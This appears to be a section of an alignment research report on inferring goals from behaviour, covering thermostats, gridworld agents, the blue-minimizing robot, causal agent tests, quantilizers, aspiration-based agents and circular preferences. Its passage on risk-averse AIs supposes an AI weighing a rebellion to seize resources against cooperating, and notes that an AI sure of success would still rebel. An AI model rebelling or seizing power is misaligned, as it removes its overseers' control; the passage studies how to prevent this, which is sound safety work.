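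The score alone does not distinguish a fit with error from a misleading fit. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' gridworld experiments, a goal narrower than the true reward explained an optimal policy better than the true reward did, and this could not be detected from the high score. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. If the cheese is the only yellow object in the grid, "wants cheese" and "wants yellow things" predict every move equally well, so an analyst who has listed only cheese as a target will get a perfect score for the wrong goal. The analyst could expose the mistake by putting a yellow sponge in the grid, but would have to think of doing so.

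## Thermostats, wall-followers and other reactive devices

A reactive device follows a fixed rule from what it senses to what it does. The standard example is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warm enough. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, spelled out how the stance explains why a thermostat closed its switch at noon: it perceived a temperature below 65 degrees, wanted 65, and thought that closing the switch would help.

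Bennett wanted such explanations to be justified by how they unify behaviour. An animal may seek food in many ways, each in response to a different sensory input, and someone who studied only the physiology would not see what those behaviours have in common. There is much less to unify in a thermostat's behaviour, because the thermostat does one thing in response to one reading.

Orseau and colleagues think the thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They discuss it only informally, but consider a simplified thermostat that registers only "cold" or "warm" and can only heat or not heat. It could follow four rules: heat when cold, heat when warm, always heat or never heat. It could also have four goals: keep the room near the setting, keep it away from the setting,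 make it as hot as possible or make it as cold as possible. Each goal has a different one of the four rules as its best strategy. If the agent/device test gives both lists equal weights and the same allowance for mistakes, it assigns a 50% probability that the thermostat is an agent, no matter how long the thermostat is observed.

A small change in how we set up the test changes this figure. If we set it up as we did for the mouse, with a single goal on the list and a separate error rate for each situation in the device description, the same ten correct responses (five cold, five warm) give a 77% probability that the thermostat is an agent.

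Weighting descriptions by length doesn't settle whether the thermostat is an agent or a device either. Suppose the rule takes 20 bits and the goal 18. Both predict every output, so the odds stay at $2^2$, or 4 to 1, in favour of an agent, however long we observe it. But Orseau and colleagues pair a doubled length penalty on goals with a penalty on devices for computing time. Under this weighting, the goal has a weight of $2^{-36}$ and the thermostat's rule takes almost no time to run, so the odds become roughly 65,000 to 1 in favour of a device.

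### Why a thermostat's g stays small

Kosoy's $g$ depends just as heavily on the baseline. Suppose the thermostat takes a reading every minute for a day, and any wrong decision leaves the room less comfortable. Drawing a policy from a uniform baseline amounts to tossing a coin at each reading, so the chance of getting all 1,440 decisions right is $2^{-1440}$. The thermostat's $g$ is then 1,440 bits, far more than the length of its goal, so it easily qualifies as an agent.

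Simplicity weighting prevents this, just as it stopped "act exactly like this brain" from scoring well. The thermostat's policy $\pi$ has a weight of about $2^{-K(\pi)}$ in the baseline, so $g$ can't exceed $K(\pi)$ by more than a constant. If $\pi$ takes 20 bits to describe, $g$ is at most about 20, and subtracting 18 bits for the goal leaves at most 2. A change of programming language can easily shift description lengths by more than that, so the score is indistinguishable from zero, and it is natural to reject the thermostat as an agent.

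A reactive system can still score well if its rule takes much longer to describe than its goal. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, includes a network that maps board positions directly to moves and plays at a high level even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A falling stone scores poorly because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics does.

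### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues ran their test on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid of walls and corridors. The grid contains four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta, and the agent description has one goal for each.

The device description is a table that assigns a move to each context the triangle can be in. The triangle sees only the cell in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty space or one of the four balloons, and it remembers its last move. Six possible observations and four possible last moves make 24 contexts, so there are $4^{24}$ possible tables, or about $2.8\times10^{14}$. One produces a wall-follower, which goes straight until it faces a wall and then turns left.

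The test estimates the table from the triangle's moves. In each context it starts by giving every move a probability of 1/4, then shifts towards the moves the triangle has already made there. If the triangle always makes the same move in a context, the probabilities of that move run 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on. Six identical moves in one context have a combined probability of 1/84, compared with 1/4,096 if the probability stayed at 1/4. A triangle running in a tight circle for 25 steps goes through four contexts about six times each, so the device description soon predicts its moves well.

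These are the results for six trajectories:

| What the triangle does | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Below 1 in 100 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 99.999% |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to the green one instead | Almost 100% |
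| Moves at random for 100 steps | 8% |

Orseau and colleagues explain the result for the detour by saying that the blue balloon is hard enough to reach to make up for the 30 wasted steps. Hardly any simple table would reach it.

The wall-follower's low score is less informative than it looks. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but they say the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" removes the temptation. Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, however, so the test didn't compare that goal with the rule, and the low score shows only that the triangle wasn't looking for a balloon.

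The test also has no category for systems that are neither agents nor devices. When the triangle moves at random, it gets a 92% probability of being a device, which means only that the agent description predicts its moves even worse than the device description does. Guessing each move with a probability of 1/4 would predict the record about 20 times better than the device description.

The fifth trajectory is the most relevant to almost-agents, because no single balloon explains it. If the agent description allows only one goal, half the journey looks like a long series of mistakes, and the probability of an agent is about one in a trillion. Including sequences of goals reverses this result. A switch at step 24 to one of four goals divides the probability of the record by about 25 × 4 = 100, but the record is some $10^{27}$ times more probable under the switching description than under the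 single-goal one.

The test also tracks the change as it happens. When the triangle turns away from its first balloon, the probability spreads over the remaining goals, and it settles on green only after the triangle has entered the middle corridor. Because the test penalises switching, a system counts as an agent only if it switches rarely. If it changed goals every two or three steps, the total penalty for switching would exceed the penalty for guessing the moves. The test can classify a switcher as an agent, but it returns a sequence of goals rather than a utility function and doesn't determine whether the abandoned balloon still matters.

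All of these verdicts rest partly on intuition. The experimenter can steer the triangle through any sequence of moves in the simulator, so there may be no hidden program to check the answer against. Orseau and colleagues say that a comparison with human judgements would be informative.

### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser. Its whole program is to roll forward, sweep the camera around, fire the laser at anything that registers as sufficiently blue, and repeat. Someone watching it in an ordinary room would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue objects.

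At least three utility functions fit the robot's behaviour there. One rewards reducing the blue in the world, another rewards reducing the blue on its camera, and a third rewards shooting at blue as often as possible. Alexander tests the obvious reading with a hologram and a colour-inverting lens, and a commenter suggests a mirror. This report adds the pot of paint to test the third reading.

| Situation | If it wants less blue in the world | If it wants less blue on its camera | If it wants as many shots at blue as possible | What it does |
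|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grey projector casts a blue hologram | Destroys the projector | Destroys the projector | Stays and keeps firing at the hologram | Fires at the hologram and rolls on |
| A lens makes yellow things look blue | Fires at things that now look yellow | Fires at yellow things | Fires at yellow things | Fires at yellow things |
| It passes a mirror | Rolls on | Shoots out its own camera | Rolls on | Rolls on |
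| It finds a pot of blue paint | Destroys the paint | Destroys the paint | Paints the room blue | Fires at the paint and rolls on |

None of the three holds in all four situations. The robot also does nothing to stop a person from fitting the lens, unless that person is wearing blue, whereas an agent that really wanted to get rid of blue would try to stop anyone.

We could patch the first goal by excluding holograms and redefining blue as whatever the current camera registers as blue. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. Each patch lengthens the description of the utility function to cover a few more situations, while the program still fits in one sentence. The only goal that fits every situation is "at each moment, fire if the camera registers blue", which is the program rewritten as a contrived utility function. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not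 a utility-maximizer". The goal belonged to whoever built the robot, perhaps a security agency whose enemies wore blue uniforms.

An extraction procedure with data only from the ordinary room would have trouble here, even with more observations, because acting on the different candidates would lead to opposite outcomes. An AI that acted on "less blue" would get rid of everything blue, while one that acted on "as many shots as possible" would fill the world with blue targets.

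It seems right to say that the robot isn't an agent, but its behaviour alone doesn't prove this. Another commenter imagined a robot that plans. It dislikes blue cells, and it believes that the world is a flat grid of coloured cells and that shooting a blue cell changes its colour. This robot would behave just like Alexander's, but it would fire at the hologram because it had a false belief, not because it lacked a goal. It would have to be incapable of learning, though, since the hologram stays blue however often the robot fires.

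### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

One reply to Alexander's essay was that the robot isn't goal-directed because its decisions don't depend on how they would affect the future. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a formal test on much the same idea. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

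They illustrate it with a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction but slips the other way with probability 0.25. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips the other way with probability 0.75, these figures swap. A mouse that wants cheese, and has enough trials to learn about the new ice, will start choosing left to end up on the right, while a mouse with a fixed habit of choosing right won't change.

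Further experiments separate the system's ends from its means, which MEG can confuse. Suppose the experimenter arranges for the cheese to arrive or not regardless of where the mouse stands. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues count a variable as part of the utility only if the policy still responds to changes in how that variable comes about after they cut off all its further effects. The resulting diagram shows which variables are decisions and which are utilities, but not the numbers that a utility function assigns. The proof that the diagram is correct also assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change, which an almost-agent fails to do.

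Kenton and colleagues make two objections to the agent/device test. One is that a goal can't compress a policy that is already very short, as when a system makes a single yes-or-no decision. The thermostat case supports this objection. The other is that the test uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it might mistake a rock that happens to block a pipe for an agent trying to stop the water. The rock is a poor example, because "stays where it is" describes its behaviour more simply than any goal does, but the objection still holds for a more complicated device that happens to suit its surroundings.

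A thermostat considered alone fails the causal test. In Levine's example, someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner, and the thermostat calls for more and more cooling as the room gets colder. Levine uses the example to introduce a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about systems that do adapt. If a system with a known utility function responds nearly optimally to every change in a large enough family, an observer can recover an approximate causal model of its environment from its policy, whereas the thermostat's behaviour contains no such model.

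The answer changes if we include the designers. If they had known that the switch would control an air conditioner, they would have wired it the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, so the training process is an agent, but the resulting policy generally isn't one after learning stops. They regard this as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

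Including the designers in the system is a reasonable way to explain where the thermostat's apparent purpose comes from, but the thermostat on its own still has no goal. The utility function we extract from the larger system is partly the designers', and they may have cared more about sales than about room temperature. A commenter on the online summary of *Discovering Agents* objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that a device plus its history of production is an odd sort of object.

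The result also depends on how the analyst draws the diagram. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the analyst leaves out the real utility variable, the variables that feed into it will appear as utilities instead. For example, a diagram of a heating system that omits the occupants' comfort will show temperature as an end in itself. Matt MacDermott, who helped to develop the causal test, later criticised it with other colleagues in the paper that introduced MEG. They point out that the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example only when the model has separate variables for the policy and the ice, although the models with and without this separation are essentially the same. They also object that the test gives a yes-or-no answer when agency is a matter of degree.

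Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, exclude thermostats because of how they process information. They distinguish systems that react without memory, systems that have memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose rules change as a result of their own activity. In their view, being the third kind of system is necessary for agency but not sufficient. They class ordinary on/off thermostats as memoryless but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch between on and off, as having memory, so the boundary between the first two kinds isn't very clear. The condition would also exclude AlphaGo, whose network follows a fixed rule once training ends, even though the goal of winning at Go predicts its moves much better than any short mechanical description.

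### Bacteria, bubbles and amoebae

The bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar with a rule not much longer than a thermostat's. If the sugar concentration is rising as it swims, it keeps going. If the concentration is falling, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. At this scale a single measurement is very noisy, so the cell has to track the trend over time. Its sensors also adapt to a steady concentration, so they respond to changes rather than to the level itself. If a sugar cube is dropped into a tray of these bacteria, they soon gather around it.

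In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth, an alignment researcher, observes that biologists routinely describe *E. coli* as gathering information, modelling its surroundings and making decisions. But their actual models are simple dynamical systems, and nobody has a method for deriving a goal from those equations. Even if we had one, the goal might not be "find food", because a cell would swim just as readily towards a useless chemical that triggered its sugar sensors.

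A bacterium differs from a bubble in boiling water in how it responds to obstacles. The bubble rises and grows as if it wanted to be as large as possible, but if it rises into an upturned jar, it stays there, although a short detour downwards would free it. A bacterium that swims into a dead end can tumble until it finds a way out. This fits William James's definition of intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. But the difference is one of degree, and the bump-and-turn vacuum cleaner also escapes from corners.

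The causal test separates the bubble from the individual bacterium more sharply, though only if we count their origins. Neither would revise its rule if its movements began to have the opposite effect. But a different environment would have favoured bacteria with a different rule, whereas nothing selected the bubble for reaching the surface.

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose to measure the intelligence of cells by how much effort they save compared with a random search:

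$$\text{search efficiency}=\log_{10}\frac{\text{expected cost of a random walk to the goal}}{\text{expected cost of the organism's own route}}.$$

They apply it to an amoeba, *Dictyostelium*, that follows a chemical signal over 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. They estimate from measurements of how the cells wander without a signal that a random walk would take between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds. The amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times faster, and its search efficiency is between 2.18 and 2.30. A different standard formula for the random walk halves the estimated time but lowers the search efficiency only to between 1.88 and 2.00.

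Chis-Ciure and Levin's formula measures competence at a known task. Before calculating the score, the analyst has to specify the possible states, the available moves and their costs, the constraints, and which states count as the goal. We therefore can't use the score to tell whether the amoeba is seeking food, a stronger signal or the other side of the dish. We could try to infer the goal by finding the one with the highest score, but that would favour absurdly specific goals. The score compares the amoeba with a random walk, which takes longer to hit a smaller target, so "reach this exact spot" would score higher than "reach the food" whenever the amoeba happened to stop on that spot. The formula has no penalty for complexity to prevent this.

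The choice of random search can also produce enormous scores. Chis-Ciure and Levin give flatworms a search efficiency of about 21 for regrowing heads that tolerate barium, a poison that destroys their original heads. They assume that a worm must change the right ten of about 2,700 genes, which gives $5.6\times10^{27}$ combinations. They then compare the time needed to try all of them with the 37 days the worms take. They call the estimate conservative because it considers so few genes, but they also assume that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked, the score would fall by about 6.

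A bubble can score very high on the same formula. A bubble one millimetre across takes about half a second to rise ten centimetres through boiling water. If it moved only by the random jostling of water molecules, covering that distance would take around $5\times10^{12}$ seconds, or 160,000 years. Its search efficiency is therefore about 13, far higher than the amoeba's. Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that the random walk must obey the same constraints as the system itself, including buoyancy. The random bubble would then rise too, and the score would drop to about zero. But an analyst could bring the amoeba's score down to zero in the same way, by counting its chemical sensors and the reflexes they trigger as constraints.

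## Machines designed not to maximise

It is doubtful whether a thermostat has a goal. Other designs do have a goal written into the program, but they are puzzling because the designer deliberately keeps the program from maximising it.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such design because utility functions tend to leave out things people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a program told to make money on the stock market. If the most profitable plan would crash the market, the utility function does not penalise the crash.

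Taylor's quantilizer needs a utility function $U$, a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions and a fraction $q$. The base distribution might record how likely a human trader is to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ as measured by $\gamma$, and draws one of those at random. Apart from ties at the cut-off, it takes action $a$ with probability

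$$P(a)=\begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $q=1$ it simply imitates the human trader, and as $q$ shrinks towards 0 it turns into a maximiser.

Because of the division by $q$, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$, so the expected harm can't exceed $1/q$ times that of imitating a human. Suppose that one in a million of the plans human traders adopt would cause a crash costing $1 billion. Imitation then has an expected cost of $1,000, and a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% has an expected cost of at most $10,000. A maximiser that ranked the crash first would cause it for certain. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. As *When to use quantilization* explains, no other rule gets more utility under the same cap on how much likelier an action can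 become, because the best way to use the cap is to give the top actions as much probability as it permits and the rest none.

### What extraction finds in a quantilizer

If the baseline is $\gamma$ itself and utilities under it are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quantilizer drawing from the top 10% averages 0.95. Since 5% of baseline policies do at least that well, $g=-\log_2 0.05$, or about 4.3 bits. In general, a quantilizer drawing from the top fraction $q$ has $g=\log_2(2/q)$, which is 1 bit for pure imitation ($q=1$) and 7.6 bits for the top 1%.

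Hardly any useful utility function can be written in 4.3 bits, so a quantilizer that makes a single decision would fail Kosoy's test. If it makes 100 independent decisions, its total averages 95 out of 100. The chance that a baseline policy does at least as well is $5^{100}/100!$, so $g$ rises to 293 bits, which is more than enough to write a utility function such as "make money".

But repetition also weakens the safeguard, since a particular sequence of 100 actions can be up to $10^{100}$ times as likely as under $\gamma$. The factor of ten still holds if the harms of separate decisions add up, but often they don't. For example, selling a block of shares every second all day might start the crash, even though selling one block is ordinary. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

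Extraction could return $U$, or it could return a threshold function that gives 1 to anything in the top 10% and 0 to the rest, which seems closer to what the quantilizer does. For a single decision, the threshold function has a $g$ of 3.3 bits, because 10% of baseline policies satisfy it perfectly. It is also longer than $U$, since it has to contain $U$, the cut-off and a description of $\gamma$. $U$ therefore ranks higher under Kosoy's rule. Over many decisions, the threshold function gains about 0.44 bits on $U$ per decision, so if a model of human trading takes a million bits, the threshold function overtakes $U$ after about 2.3 million decisions.

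MEG has no penalty for complexity, so it reaches the threshold function much sooner. Suppose a quantilizer has ten actions worth 1 to 10 and picks one of the best two with equal probability. The true utility scores 1.35 nats as an explanation of its choices. The threshold function, which treats the best two as equally good and the others as equally bad, scores 1.61 nats.

Both functions are misleading fits. If a helper built on *PreDCA* had the trading quantilizer as its user and extracted $U$, the helper would choose the crash. If it extracted the threshold function, every plan in the top 10% would get the maximum score, so it could choose the crash every time. The quantilizer's protection comes from spreading its choices across plans, and no utility function over outcomes makes spreading them strictly better than settling on one plan.

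Taylor had considered a similar danger, that a satisficer (a system that accepts any result above some threshold) might build a maximiser because that is a very effective way to clear the threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so as long as building a maximiser is a rare action under $\gamma$. A helper that maximised the extracted $U$ would be the same kind of machine, but somebody else would have built it.

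### Where the restraint belongs

One could object that $U$ is the right answer because the quantilizer's goal is money and its decision rule only restrains how it pursues that goal. On that view, the extraction worked, and the mistake was to give the result to a system without that restraint. The alternative is to write the restraint into the utility function, so that whoever extracts the goal also gets the restraint.

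Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) takes the second approach. It proposes training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, ideally with

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose $\alpha=0.01$, and the AI has a 50% chance of seizing a vast fortune by rebelling and a 51% chance of being paid if it cooperates. Since $u$ never exceeds 1, rebelling is worth at most 0.5. A promised payment of $394 is worth $0.51\times(1-e^{-3.94})$, just over 0.5, so the AI cooperates. A helper that extracted this function and maximised it would turn down the same gamble.

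However, the restraint only works against gambles. Forethought acknowledges that an AI nearly certain of success would still rebel, and a helper might be far more powerful than the system whose utility it had extracted. The curve also has to be roughly right. If $\alpha$ is too large, the AI will choose a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10 over a 51% chance of receiving $394.

In return, the AI has no obvious reason to remove its restraint, because without it the AI would do worse by its own utility function. A quantilizer, by contrast, would score higher on $U$ without its restraint, and the only thing preventing it from removing the restraint is that such a step is rare under $\gamma$. When a reader asked about quantilizers, Forethought replied that diminishing marginal utility, unlike quantilizing, is compatible with maximising expected utility, and that nobody yet knows how to train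 a quantilizer.

A commenter on *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* prefers restraining the decision rule to adding penalties for side effects to the utility function. The commenter thinks such penalties treat one symptom of an imperfect goal, whereas optimising less hard deals with the cause. That seems right where the designers can't list what they left out. A penalty for crashing the market helps only if someone thought of crashes, but the quantilizer's bound also covers harms that nobody thought of.

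The bound depends on how safe $\gamma$ is, though, and it limits what the system can achieve. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful. It also says that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. The simplest method is to sample actions from $\gamma$ and keep the best, which takes about 100 samples to find one in the top 1% and about a million to find one in the top millionth.

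The decision rule can itself follow from doubts about the utility function. Suppose $U$ overstates the true value of each action by some unknown amount, and all the designer knows is that the overstatement averages at most $k$ under $\gamma$. In the worst case it is concentrated on the actions whose probability the system has raised most. The value the system can guarantee is then

$$E_P[U]-k\,\max_a\frac{P(a)}{\gamma(a)}.$$

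With evenly spread utilities, a quantilizer guarantees $1-q/2-k/q$. If $k=0.005$, this guarantee is highest at $q=10\%$, where it is 0.90. Pure imitation and a 1% quantilizer each guarantee only 0.495, so a designer with this much doubt should build the 10% quantilizer.

A better extraction procedure would therefore return $U$ together with $\gamma$ and $k$, so that a helper could be as careful as the original. But we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system draws from the top 10% out of caution or because it can't do any better, and this is much harder to tell with people.

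### Aiming for an average

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his collaborators design agents that have nothing to maximise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes agents that try to bring the expected total of some quantity into an acceptable range, called an aspiration. A range of "at least four" would still allow maximising, but a target of exactly four usually rules it out.

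*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* presents the simplest case, with one quantity and one target value. The agent has a model of its environment and proceeds as follows:

1. Working backwards from the end of the task, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals attainable from each situation and after each action.
2. For each action now available, it finds the attainable total closest to its target.
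3. It picks one action whose total is at or below the target and one whose total is at or above it, and randomises between them so that the average equals the target.
4. Once it sees the result, it sets a new target for the remaining steps, at the same relative position between the new lowest and highest totals.

Suppose a robot has to bring home four logs on average. It can bring between one and three from a shed. It can also go to a timber yard, which is open half the time and supplies between 12 and 20 logs when open, so a trip there yields between 6 and 10 on average. The closest averages to four are three from the shed and six from the yard. The robot therefore goes to the yard with probability 1/3 and to the shed otherwise, since $\tfrac23\times3+\tfrac13\times6=4$.

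If the target were 7 logs, the robot could meet it using only the yard. Because 7 is a quarter of the way from 6 to 10, the robot would aim for a quarter of the way from 12 to 20 if it found the yard open. That is 14 logs, and half of 14 is 7. Repeating this calculation at every step guarantees that the average matches the target, provided that the target is attainable and the model is accurate.

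An agent can achieve the right average and still behave terribly. A heating system asked for 20 degrees on average could toss a coin between 0 and 40. The designers respond that many policies usually meet a given target, which leaves room to choose a safe one. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variation in the total low, that resemble what a human would do, or that avoid situations from which a malfunctioning agent could make its surroundings very unpredictable. They advise against strictly optimising any of these criteria, since that would bring back the original problem, and propose choosing at random, with safer actions more likely to be picked.

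Their full algorithm handles several quantities at once. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. The acceptable outcomes are a set of triples (oranges, apples, cost), and the agent never has to combine the three numbers into one score.

### Why no utility function fits

Suppose an agent aims for an expected value of exactly 1. A fair coin flip between 0 and 2 is acceptable, but getting 0 or 2 for certain is not. If the agent prefers acceptable options to unacceptable ones, its preferences violate the independence axiom.

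Let A be the coin flip, B a sure 0 and C a sure 2. Since the agent prefers A to B, it should also prefer an even gamble between A and C to one between B and C. The gamble between B and C is the same as the coin flip. The gamble between A and C yields 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an expected value of 1.5. The agent would therefore have to prefer this gamble to the flip, although only the flip meets the target.

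The flip's expected utility is the average of $u(0)$ and $u(2)$, which can't exceed both. This also limits Kosoy's score, $g$. With four options (sure 0, sure 1, sure 2 and the flip) and a baseline that picks each equally often, an agent whose choice is uniquely best has a $g$ of 2 bits. An agent that chooses the flip has a $g$ of at most 1 bit, because sure 0 or sure 2 always does at least as well, so at least two of the four baseline policies match or beat the agent's choice.

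| Utility function | Sure 0 | Sure 1 | Sure 2 | Flip | $g$ of choosing the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 bit |
| $(2-x)^2$ | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 bit |
| $-(x-1)^2$ | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 bits |

The third function expresses the natural guess that the agent wants to end up near 1, and it gets the lowest possible score. The other two are equally simple and get the highest possible score, but one peaks at 2 and the other at 0. Extraction therefore does not settle which of these two opposite goals to assign to the agent, and a helper acting on either would bring about a guaranteed outcome that the agent rejects.

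The result changes if the agent picks the flip half the time and the sure 1 the other half, since both meet its target. Its average utility under $-(x-1)^2$ is then −0.5. Only the sure 1 gives at least that much, so $g$ is the full 2 bits. Two agents with the same target can therefore get very different scores because they choose differently among the options that meet it.

### Agents, or maximisers of something else?

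These designs still seem to be agents. The log-fetching robot models its surroundings, plans several steps ahead and corrects its course. It passes the causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed, because if the yard supplied half as many logs, the robot would go there more often. The description "it aims for four logs on average" is short, and it predicts that average in places the robot has never been, where a table of its past movements would be useless. The only thing we can't do is describe its aim by assigning a number to each outcome. The example therefore counts against using the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as a test of agency.

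The robot can be described as maximising the negative of the distance between its expected total and four, and the quantilizer as maximising the guaranteed value given above. Both quantities depend on a policy's whole distribution of results. Kosoy's formula covers only utility functions whose values are averaged over outcomes, so it leaves out both.

Redescribing the outcomes lets the measure cover these machines. If "2, after a fair coin flip" is a different outcome from "a sure 2", a utility function can assign 1 to every outcome of an acceptable gamble and 0 to every other outcome. Independence then holds, and a helper maximising this function would choose the flip or the sure 1, as it should. But $g$ is still only 1 bit, because two of the four options satisfy the function perfectly. The function also takes longer to write than $x^2$, and nobody can evaluate it from what happened alone,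 because it depends on what might have happened instead. Allowing such functions also allows many more contrived ones, so the complexity penalty has more functions to exclude.

There may also be a maximiser elsewhere in the system. Dima and colleagues point out that aspirations arise naturally as subtasks when the top level of a system maximises something and sets targets for the lower levels. A company that maximises profit might tell its warehouse to keep an average of four pallets in stock. Someone who studied only the warehouse would at best discover the four-pallet target, but a helper trying to serve the company would need to know about the profit.

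## Choosers whose preferences run in a circle

An agent that aims for an average violates independence, but it can still rank its options from best to worst. A chooser that takes A over B, B over C and C over A can't, because its preferences violate transitivity. No utility function represents these choices, since it would have to satisfy $u(A)>u(B)>u(C)>u(A)$.

The usual argument that such preferences are irrational is the money pump. Someone with these preferences who holds A will swap it for C, swap C for B, and then pay a small fee to swap B for A. They now have what they started with, minus the fee, and the cycle can repeat. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses arguments of this kind to defend each axiom of expected utility theory in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). In his example, a dean leads a job candidate through a cycle of three contracts, and the candidate has lost $60 by the time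 the dean returns to the first offer.

A candidate who sees all three trades coming can avoid the loss. She knows that if she holds B she will pay to get A back, so accepting B means ending up with A minus the fee. She prefers C to that, so she takes C and stops trading. According to the essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, Gustafsson accepts that the simple pump fails against such a person, but modified offers can still exploit her. The essay questions the modified pumps' assumption that the rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Someone who remembers what she has given up could refuse to buy it back.

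This dispute is about whether circular preferences are rational. An agency measure has to give them a score either way.

### Scoring the circle

Suppose a chooser faces the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A equally often. It has eight possible deterministic policies. Six follow a ranking of the three options. The other two are circular: one chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other makes the opposite choice in each pair.

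The circular chooser gets each option once, so its total utility is $u(A)+u(B)+u(C)$. This equals the average over all eight policies, whatever the values of A, B and C, because each option appears in two pairs and a random policy picks it half the time. With values of 3, 2 and 1, the six ranking policies total 8, 7, 7, 5, 5 and 4, and the two circular ones total 6. Five of the eight policies, including its own, do at least as well as the circular chooser, so its $g$ is $\log_2(8/5)$, or about 0.68 bits. Any other set of distinct values gives the same result, and ties only lower it. A chooser that follows a ranking has a $g$ of 3 bits, because no other policy has as high a total when the utilities match that ranking.

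MEG is exactly zero. Its model of a goal-directed chooser picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. For the circular chooser, the three utility gaps are $u(A)-u(B)$, $u(B)-u(C)$ and $u(C)-u(A)$, which sum to zero. The function $\log\sigma$ is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so its average over several gaps can't exceed its value at the average gap:

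$$\tfrac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_i)\ \le\ \log\sigma(0)=\log\tfrac12.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ are the three gaps. The right-hand side is what a coin flip achieves, so no utility function over the three options predicts the choices better than chance.

The epsilon-greedy model that Orseau and colleagues use does slightly better. The ranking A, B, C correctly predicts two of the three choices. With an error rate of one third, it gives each choice an average log probability of −0.637, compared with −0.693 for a coin flip, a gain of about 0.06 nats per choice. The two models give different results because the ranking's one wrong prediction is for the choice between A and C, the pair with the widest gap in utility. MEG's model treats a mistake as less likely the more utility it loses, while the epsilon-greedy model treats all mistakes as equally likely.

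However, a device table predicts every choice the circular chooser makes, so the agent/device test firmly rejects the chooser as an agent. The table below assumes 30 choices, ten from each pair, and a list of six goals, one for each possible ranking. The coin in the last row happens to split every pair five to five.

| Chooser | Highest $g$ (bits) | Probability of being an agent | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
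| Follows a ranking | 3 | 93% | 0.69 |
| Goes round in a circle | 0.68 | About 1 in 700,000 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.68 | 82% | 0 |

Kosoy's measure and MEG can't distinguish the circular chooser from the coin, even though the chooser is perfectly predictable and the coin is random. Both measures score how much it helps to attach a number to each option, and this doesn't help with the circular chooser. The agent/device test gives the coin an 82% probability of being an agent only because the test has no third category and the agent description has fewer unknown numbers to estimate.

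A circular chooser with more options still has a low $g$. Suppose eleven options are arranged in a circle, and the chooser takes from each pair the option that is fewer steps clockwise from the other. Each option then beats five others, so the total is again exactly average. Reversing every choice of a policy turns a total above the average into one equally far below it, so at least half of all policies do at least as well as the average. The clockwise chooser's $g$ therefore never exceeds 1 bit. A chooser that ranks the eleven options has a $g$ of 55 bits, one for each pair.

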